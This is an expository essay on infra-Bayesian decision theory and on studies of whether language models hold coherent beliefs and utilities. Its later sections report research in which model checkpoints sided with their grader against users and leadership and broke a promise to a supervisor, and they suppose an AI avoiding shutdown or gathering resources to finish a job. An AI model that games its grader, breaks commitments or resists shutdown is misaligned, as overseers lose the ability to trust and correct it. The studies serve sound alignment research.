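### What a robust learner can guarantee

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and sees the outcome of each choice. In a robust bandit problem, each hypothesis assigns each option a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over outcomes. An adversary picks a distribution from the set in every round and can base this choice on the agent's past behaviour.

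Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but the robot can only narrow down what people will do, and people may react to what it did before. The theory still assumes realizability, meaning that one of the robot's hypotheses must be true. This assumption is much easier to satisfy when a hypothesis can be true without describing the people precisely.

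The agent's regret over *T* rounds is

*R* = *T* × *V** − (expected total reward)

where *V** is the highest lower expectation that any option has under the true hypothesis. Suppose the robot can use two corridors. One is clear at least 60% of the time, and the other is clear between 40% and 100% of the time, depending on the people in the house. *V** is then 0.6. If the second corridor happens to stay clear for a year, a robot that always takes the first has no regret, even though it could have done much better.

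This benchmark is stricter than it looks because several hypotheses can be true at once. If the robot's class also includes the true hypothesis that the second corridor is clear at least 90% of the time, the robot must eventually earn about 0.9 to have low regret on that hypothesis. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis will take advantage of favorable conditions to the extent that its hypotheses can describe them.

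Their method makes predictions with a market, as logical induction does. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are far from it. Another bettor profits if the market is too optimistic about rewards. The market sets its odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so none of them can keep making money. With a million hypotheses, the market's total error relative to a true hypothesis, on a standard measure of squared distance, has at least a 99% chance of staying below ln(2 × 10^6/0.01), or about 19, regardless of the number of rounds. The agent uses the predictions to choose options that either yield high rewards or help to distinguish the remaining hypotheses.

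For robots that face a series of episodes, each with *H* steps, *S* possible states and *A* actions, the regret after *T* episodes grows roughly as

*H* × √(*S*³ × *A* × *T*).

The earlier bound on regret grew as *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of episodes. Multiplying the number of episodes by 1,000 divides the earlier bound on average regret per episode by 10, and the new one by about 32. For linear robust bandits, in which linear equations connect the options to the outcomes, Appel and Kosoy's bound is proportional to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, as in ordinary linear bandits, while the earlier bound was proportional to the square of that number. But their algorithms can take far too long to run.

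In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found a special case that a computer can handle. The options and the outcomes each fill a ball, in any number of dimensions, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the option and the average outcome must satisfy. The equations can leave part of the outcome to the adversary. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that summarizes which combinations of option and average outcome it has seen. It repeats one option until the average strays too far outside the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. In *T* rounds, it chooses only about log *T* times. Kosoy and Pathak first proved that the regret grows as *T*^(2/3), and the AI model GPT-6 Astra, using their notes, improved this to about √*T*. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means a regret of roughly 1,000 instead of 10,000. No learner can do much better than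 √*T*.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the set of all ways to divide a probability of 1 among a finite list of outcomes) or letting the options fill a general shape with flat sides. In both cases, finding the best option is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which that step is easy but learning is still hard. The simplex result is the most discouraging because many real decisions are naturally described with a list of distinct outcomes. Credal sets make realizability more plausible without generally making learning feasible.

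### The lever that pays best

Aryal and colleagues also compared Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents on a bandit with a trap. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Some worlds are safe, but in risky worlds the agent sometimes loses 1,000 when it pulls the better lever. The reported regrets imply that a run lasts about 100 pulls and that the loss occurs on about 1% of pulls of the trapped lever.

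Both kinds of agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which lever was better. The Bayesian also assigned a probability to the world being risky, while the infra-Bayesian considered the worst case.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
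| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian with the bad prior did terribly even though realizability held, meaning that the truth was among its hypotheses. It gave risky worlds a probability of 1%, but it didn't learn in time because safe and risky worlds look almost identical until the first catastrophe, and each pull without one makes the world seem slightly safer. Thompson sampling hardly helped, with a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

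The Bayesian's prior also had to be quite extreme to cause this. In a risky world, pulling the trapped lever loses the agent about 10 on average. If the agent knows which lever pays better and thinks the world is risky with probability *q*, it values the better lever at 0.7 − 10*q* and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the better lever whenever *q* is above 4%. A Bayesian who gave a risky world a probability of one half would have been as careful as the infra-Bayesian.

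In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent kept pulling the worse lever out of caution and lost about 0.4 each time. Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how common risky worlds are, which the agent did not estimate. The experiment shows that the maximin rule protects an agent from one kind of bad prior, but it doesn't test what happens when every hypothesis is false.

### Was AIXI already a pessimist?

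Some programs in AIXI's prior stop making predictions partway through, and theorists have often interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) suggests interpreting it as ignorance. Suppose a program gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1 and a 30% chance of being 0. The missing 20% could be divided between 0 and 1 in any way, so the probability of a 1 lies between 50% and 70%. The credal set contains the probability distributions produced by every such division.

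Wyeth and Hutter then value each policy by its lowest expected utility over this set. If rewards are never negative and can always be zero, this equals AIXI's usual value exactly. In the worst case, the agent receives no more reward after the predictions stop, which is worth the same as dying. So standard AIXI already follows a maximin rule for its missing probability. It still averages over programs in the ordinary way, and the problem of the dogmatic prior remains.

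Interpreting missing probability as death or as ignorance can lead to different choices when every reward is positive. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action always earns 1, while a dangerous action earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the dangerous action is worth 2/3, so the agent plays it safe. If it means ignorance, the agent assumes it will earn at least 1 at every step, so the dangerous policy is worth 4/3 and the agent chooses it. Assuming the worst makes this agent more reckless because the possibilities it considers don't include death.

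A technical advantage of treating the missing probability as ignorance is that a program can approximate the value from below whenever the utility is never negative and can itself be approximated from below. This can fail when the missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death and rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

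### Refusing a certain gain

Elga argued in 2010 that credal sets lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a coin's bias, so its probability of heads covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Someone offers it two bets, one after the other:

- Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails.
- Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails.

Bet A wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet has a lower expectation of −10, so a maximin agent that considers them separately refuses both, even though taking both would earn 5 for certain. An agent with a precise probability *p* of heads never refuses both, because A has an expected value of 15 − 25*p* and B has an expected value of 25*p* − 10, and at least one of these is always positive.

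Elga claimed that no reasonable decision rule for credal sets could forbid refusing both bets, but he accepted the correction after other philosophers found rules that do. The maximin rule forbids it if the agent knows that both offers are coming and chooses a plan for both. Taking both guarantees 5, taking neither guarantees 0, and taking only one could lose 10. Once the agent has accepted A, maximin also favors accepting B. Planning ahead solves the problem, as it does with money pumps, but an agent that learns about B only after refusing A will still refuse B.

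The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele think it can even be reasonable for an agent to have the option of refusing both bets. They argue that Elga's reasoning proves too much, because it would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable.

### When evidence makes a belief vaguer

The philosopher Roger White described a stranger problem, in which an agent knows nothing about a statement, so its probability for the statement covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether the statement is true writes it on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, then paints over the coin's markings so the agent can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, the agent's probability of heads is exactly 1/2. The coin then lands with the statement facing up. This means it landed heads if and only if the statement is true,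 so the agent's probability of heads now also covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

The same thing happens if the statement's negation faces up. The agent therefore knows in advance that looking at the coin will replace a precise belief with a completely vague one, an effect called dilation.

Defenders of credal sets reply that the evidence only seems irrelevant. Someone confident that the statement is true should treat seeing it as strong evidence for heads, and someone confident that it is false should treat it as strong evidence for tails. These people would agree on the probability of heads before the toss and disagree afterwards, without any of them having made a mistake. The vague beliefs that the two possible observations produce also differ, because heads goes with the truth of the statement in one and with its falsehood in the other. This explanation is convincing about belief, but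 dilation can still affect decisions.

Suppose the agent can bet on heads, winning 3 or losing 2. Before it looks, the bet is worth 0.5. If it looks and then conditionalizes every distribution in its set, the bet's lowest expected value across the set is −2 whichever side is up, so it refuses the bet. It would therefore pay up to 0.5 to avoid looking, although looking is free. Good's theorem that free information never hurts thus fails for this agent, and an AI that avoided information like this might also avoid asking people what they want. Bradley and Steele have argued that part of Good's result still holds for credal sets.

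The infra-Bayesian update avoids the problem if the agent planned to bet whatever it saw. Suppose the statement faces up. Refusing now has a worst case of −1, because if the statement is true, the planned bet would have lost 2 in the branch that didn't happen, which had probability 1/2. Betting has a total value of 0.5 whether or not the statement is true, because the gain in one branch outweighs the loss in the other. So the agent bets and has no reason to avoid looking, but only because it still counts the branch that didn't happen.

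### How large should the set be?

An agent that assumes the worst about everything could hardly act, since almost any action might end in disaster. Infra-Bayesians usually avoid this by giving ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses and applying the worst case only within each one. Suppose an agent gives 95% to a normal bandit problem and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a meteor strike. The second hypothesis has the same terrible worst case whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. An agent can also learn a hypothesis that puts an upper limit on some danger, and then guard against it less.

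An agent assumes the worst within a hypothesis so that, if the hypothesis is true, it can expect at least the value it calculated. It would have no such guarantee if it assumed the best or averaged over possibilities for which it has no probabilities.

But this guarantee can stop an agent from learning. Aryal and colleagues ran a bandit with two levers whose chances of paying could change at every step, the first between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. Their agent always pulled the second lever, and would have continued even if the first had paid more often for years. They consider this correct, because an adversary could make the first lever look good and then change it. If nobody controlled the levers, ignoring the first lever's record would be a poor policy. Here, too, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed probabilities would have chosen the second lever.

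A set that is too large can also prevent learning altogether. Suppose a coin is either fair or double-headed, and the agent's probability that it is double-headed covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Conditionalizing every distribution in the set leaves that range unchanged after any number of heads, because every final probability can be reached from some prior. If the range starts at 1% to 99% instead, ten heads in a row raise the lower end to about 91%. Walley accepted that an agent cannot learn from complete ignorance and recommended sets that stop slightly short of it. Such sets allow learning, but its speed depends on how far short they stop.

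When a choice has very distant consequences, even a reasonable set of probabilities might be too wide to favor any option. *Should you go with your best guess?* suggests that if our beliefs should be indeterminate, we may have no idea whether our actions make the far future better or worse on the whole.

A set that is too small has the same weakness as a bad prior. In the trap experiment, the infra-Bayesian allowed the probability of a risky world to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose its designers had been fairly sure the world was safe and set the upper limit at 3%. Once the agent knew which lever paid better, that lever's worst-case expected payoff would have been 0.7 − 10 × 0.03 = 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the other. The agent would have kept pulling the trapped lever, like the Bayesian who thought the risk was 1%.

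## Do trained AI systems behave like ideal Bayesians?

Researchers programmed a prior or a credal set into the agents that faced the trapped lever. Developers instead train a large language model to predict text and then adjust it with feedback and rewards, and this training produces whatever the model has in place of a prior or a utility function. Only experiments can show how closely the model resembles an ideal Bayesian, and the answer could differ between its beliefs and its preferences.

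### Why predicting text rewards Bayesian updating

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large amount of text. Its predictions are scored by log loss, the same measure used in the 20-bit bound. Suppose the text consists of records of coin tosses, half from fair coins and half from double-headed ones. Among the records that begin with heads, the next toss is heads 5/6 of the time, the same probability the coin agent reached by conditionalizing. A model that assigns heads a probability of 5/6 has an average loss of 0.65 bits on that toss, and any other probability gives a higher average loss. The model doesn't need to be given Bayes' rule, because the mix of coins in the training data serves as the prior.

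Some researchers deliberately train AI systems to approximate Bayesian prediction. They choose a prior, generate many small datasets from it, and train a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to make predictions about them. According to *Position* (2025), such prior-fitted networks can perform Bayesian prediction for many priors. But *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) concludes that this ability depends on the training environment and isn't inherent in transformers.

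A perfect Bayesian predictor of text can also be incoherent about the world. Suppose most writers give a flood a 10% chance but give "an earthquake that causes a flood" a 15% chance. These numbers can't both be right, but a model that predicts what people write should reproduce them. This is one reason the Scientist AI proposal calls for training data that attributes claims to their authors.

### Beliefs inside a small network

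*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports something like a posterior inside small transformers trained on strings of symbols from a process with three hidden states. Someone who knows the process but sees only the symbols can calculate a probability for each hidden state and update it after every symbol. The three probabilities sum to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and for this process the possible points form a fractal.

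The researchers recorded the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. They found a flat projection that closely matched the fractal, although training had rewarded the network only for predicting symbols. This is good evidence that learning to predict can produce Bayesian beliefs, but the case was very favourable because the process was simple and the network trained on data from the same process it had to predict.

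### Imaginary patients

Language models can also learn from examples in a prompt without further training, and many researchers have suggested that this in-context learning is roughly Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* using the martingale property, which requires a forecaster's current prediction to equal its expected future prediction.

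Laplace's rule has this property. After two heads in three tosses, it gives heads a probability of 3/5. Another head would raise this to 4/6 and a tail would lower it to 3/6, so the probability-weighted average is 3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5. Imagining the next toss therefore doesn't change the forecast on average, which makes sense because an imagined toss provides no evidence.

Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients. The company has results for 50 and asks a language model to fill in the rest. The order of the patients is irrelevant, but if the model's forecasts drift as it adds imaginary patients, the company's answer will depend on which patient it asks about first.

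Falck and colleagues ran three experiments on artificial data with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, all now old models. The property held over short runs of generated data, but the forecasts drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian's would. They concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian.

That is a little too strong. A Bayesian who suspected a trend could reasonably make different forecasts for patient 51 and patient 100. Any model that generates text one token at a time gives every sequence a definite probability, so its forecasts match those of a Bayesian with some prior, however odd. The experiments show that these models didn't have the prior that suited the task. Prior-fitted networks come closer, though according to *Position* they become slightly too confident over the first few generated points and then hold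 steady.

Scale may help too. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families, all trained only to predict text, and found that larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

### Do the probabilities add up?

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models from 2026 on the law of total probability. In one problem, newspapers of varying reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability of closure is 30.7%. One of the papers has a 25.8% chance of being careful, and the plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that paper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. These numbers fit together:

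0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked each model for such numbers in separate conversations, so it couldn't adjust one answer to match another, and measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists when the question is reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
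| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The last column is a root-mean-square, so a few large gaps can push it above the average. It is statistically distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

The gaps almost disappeared in simple problems that stated every probability. They were largest in problems that described reliability only in words and combined several claims, where they averaged 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.80 for Haiku. Longer reasoning didn't reduce the gaps. Within every model, answers with larger gaps were less accurate, so users can treat a large gap as a sign that an answer may be bad, even when nobody knows the right one.

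Scientist AI is supposed to average over possible explanations in this way. Asking again won't remove a persistent gap. None of the seven models had Scientist AI's training, which penalizes such inconsistencies. Potash also used only problems with answers between 10% and 90%, while a guardrail has to estimate the probability of rare disasters.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses the Dutch book argument to measure how incoherent models' probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models how likely a stock's return was to fall in various ranges, then calculated the largest profit that someone betting against those probabilities could guarantee. One model gave a small loss a probability of 40%, a small gain 38.33%, and one or the other 81.67%. Someone could buy a bet that pays $1 on the loss and another on the gain for a total of 78.33 cents, then sell a $1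 bet on either outcome for 81.67 cents, for a guaranteed profit of about 3.3 cents on $3 of bets.

The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar against GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones were usually more accurate. Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant details in the prompt, which an agent with one prior over stock returns would ignore, could increase its losses tenfold.

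How serious this incoherence is depends on the standard. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), no more than 0.21% of the pairs of statements tested had exactly coherent probabilities. But the median adjustment needed to make them coherent was only 1.5 percentage points for the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical uses of drugs and 6.2 for definitions of words. People aren't coherent either; *Beyond Calibration* (2026) notes that when they judge three or more possibilities, one of which must be true, their probabilities add up to more than 1.

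### Can one utility function describe a model's choices?

To look for a utility function in a language model, researchers ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and 23 models that are now old. They gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities with mean μ and variance σ², and modelled the choices as

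P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard bell curve. If *x* has a mean 1 higher than *y* and both variances are 1/2, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

This formula predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. For the largest models, cycles like the fruit agent's appeared in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of the outcomes than smaller models' were. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own preferences had changed a lot.

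These results fit the coherence argument's prediction that more capable systems look more like expected utility maximizers. But when choosing between money now and money later, larger models discounted hyperbolically, as people do, which fits the prediction less well. Someone who discounts this way can have coherent preferences at any one moment and still reverse them over time. For example, they may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but take the $100 once the 30 days have passed.

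The utilities also depend on the wording. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic reran the experiment and got a ratio of about six with the original wording, but only 1.7 when each option also stated who would die. The lead researcher replied that the two wordings describe different situations, but agreed that the models have no single utility function. Letting the models reason before answering also brought the ratios much closer to one. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found similar problems with surveys that try to measure models' cultural values.

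Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. This is reasonable if a model that always picks the first option is simply indifferent, but it can also create order where there was none. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They used six levels of severity and both orders of presentation, which gave 60 sets of choices:

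- A single ranking of moral principles matched the majority choice on every pair in 36 sets, but only eight sets followed a ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of these, Grok moved physical harm from the worst violation to the second least bad.
- After averaging, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of those models, the average ranking matched none of the rankings in the individual sets.

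Wasson and colleagues took the probabilities from the first token of each answer, with reasoning switched off, so models that reason before answering may be more consistent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model can behave like a company board whose members each have consistent preferences but whose votes form a cycle. They tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items per task. In nearly every case, a single ordering with random noise couldn't explain the inconsistencies, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. A mixture of several orderings often predicted the choices better. The number of orderings varied by task. Gemma 4 31B, for example, needed one for the moral dilemmas and about three for the jokes.

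Wasson and colleagues also tested whether each of their 60 sets fit a mixture of rankings, and only 13 did. The two results are compatible, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ordering without fitting them exactly. Neither result supports the idea of one stable utility function.

Models are inconsistent about other people's preferences too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a traveller's or tenant's tastes and asked what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay up to $300 for one flight and $240 for another, they should be indifferent between the two when the first costs $60 more. The models' answers about what someone would pay persistently disagreed with their answers about when that person would be indifferent, even when repeated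 answers were averaged. The off-switch game assumes that the robot has a single probability distribution over what an action is worth to a human, but a language model in that role might have a different one for each way of asking.

### Do these preferences motivate anything?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility measurements on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, so the preferences were consistent within that format. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition.

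If the fitted utilities worked as goals, models should have written better when the prize was something they ranked highly. Judges who didn't know the prize preferred the work written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because work written under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons. The prizes did have some effect, since work written for a harmful prize won only 40.5% of comparisons against work written for no prize.

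The models did no better for a preferred outcome than for no prize. Equal work for two good prizes proves little by itself, because an ideal agent that could write better without giving anything up would do its best for any outcome it liked. The utilities describe how models answer a certain kind of question, and there is little evidence here that they drive behaviour elsewhere. *Do LLMs have desires* reports that telling models to try hard made no difference on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, apparently because models already do their best on those.

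### Training towards a grader's approval

Reinforcement learning pushes a model towards a specific goal, a high score from its grader. A model that pursues the score behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by training copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In the other set, their preferences were reversed. If the model's behaviour follows the grader in both cases, it is probably seeking reward.

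They applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. At first, the documents disagreed about harmless coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend towards the grader was clear in only two of the four evaluations that the researchers studied most closely.

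In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, although it couldn't finish its task without one. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint acted much as decision theory would predict for an agent whose goal is reward. Its goal stayed the same, and its behaviour changed with its beliefs about how to achieve that goal. Its honesty in the last column is not very reassuring, because it seems to depend on what the grader rewards.

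Training models to cheat on tests strengthened the effect. On one choice of coding style, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

This is the best evidence so far that training can move a model towards one consistent aim, but the model may have that aim only in some contexts. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. For example, a model might consider its grader in coding tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

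### One task or every task?

Current models often predict like a Bayesian within a single task and rank outcomes consistently within a single questionnaire. They could do both without having one prior for every task or a utility function that guides the rest of their behaviour, and the evidence that they have either is weak.

Several alignment arguments need the stronger kind of consistency. An AI has a reason to protect its goals from change only if those goals last beyond the current conversation. The shutdown theorems assume that preferences between two lotteries don't depend on which other options are available. Deference through uncertainty requires the AI to use the same beliefs about human values when doing its task and when responding to the off switch. A model whose estimates vary with the wording might therefore defer in one conversation and not in another. Scientist AI needs probabilities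 that are consistent across a very wide range of questions, though it doesn't need a utility function.

Other arguments make weaker assumptions. The world-model theorem assumes only that an agent is competent at a range of goals, and the argument from retargetable training assumes only that developers can steer a system towards many different outcomes.

Even an argument that depends on an AI having a single aim may not require that aim to be permanent. An AI that works on one job for several days could gather resources or avoid shutdown to finish it, then pursue something unrelated in its next job. Most of the coherence tests use isolated questions, so they don't measure how steady an aim is over a job that long. The o3 experiment is closer to this situation. In it, the late checkpoint usually broke its promise to finish a single coding task when it had learned that the grader would reward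 doing so.
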